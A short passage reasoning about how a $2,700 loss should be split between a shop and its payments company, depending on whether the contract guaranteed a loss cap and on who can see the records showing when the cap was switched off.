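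The shop should bear the first $1,800. If the payments company promised the cap in the contract, it should bear most or all of the remaining $900, because the cap is meant to limit losses when a merchant's own checks fail. If the contract describes the cap as an optional aid with no guarantee, the shop may recover nothing. The ledger proves that the three payments were made, but only the payments company's change records show who switched off the cap and when. When it signs the contract, the shop should therefore ask for the right to see those records.
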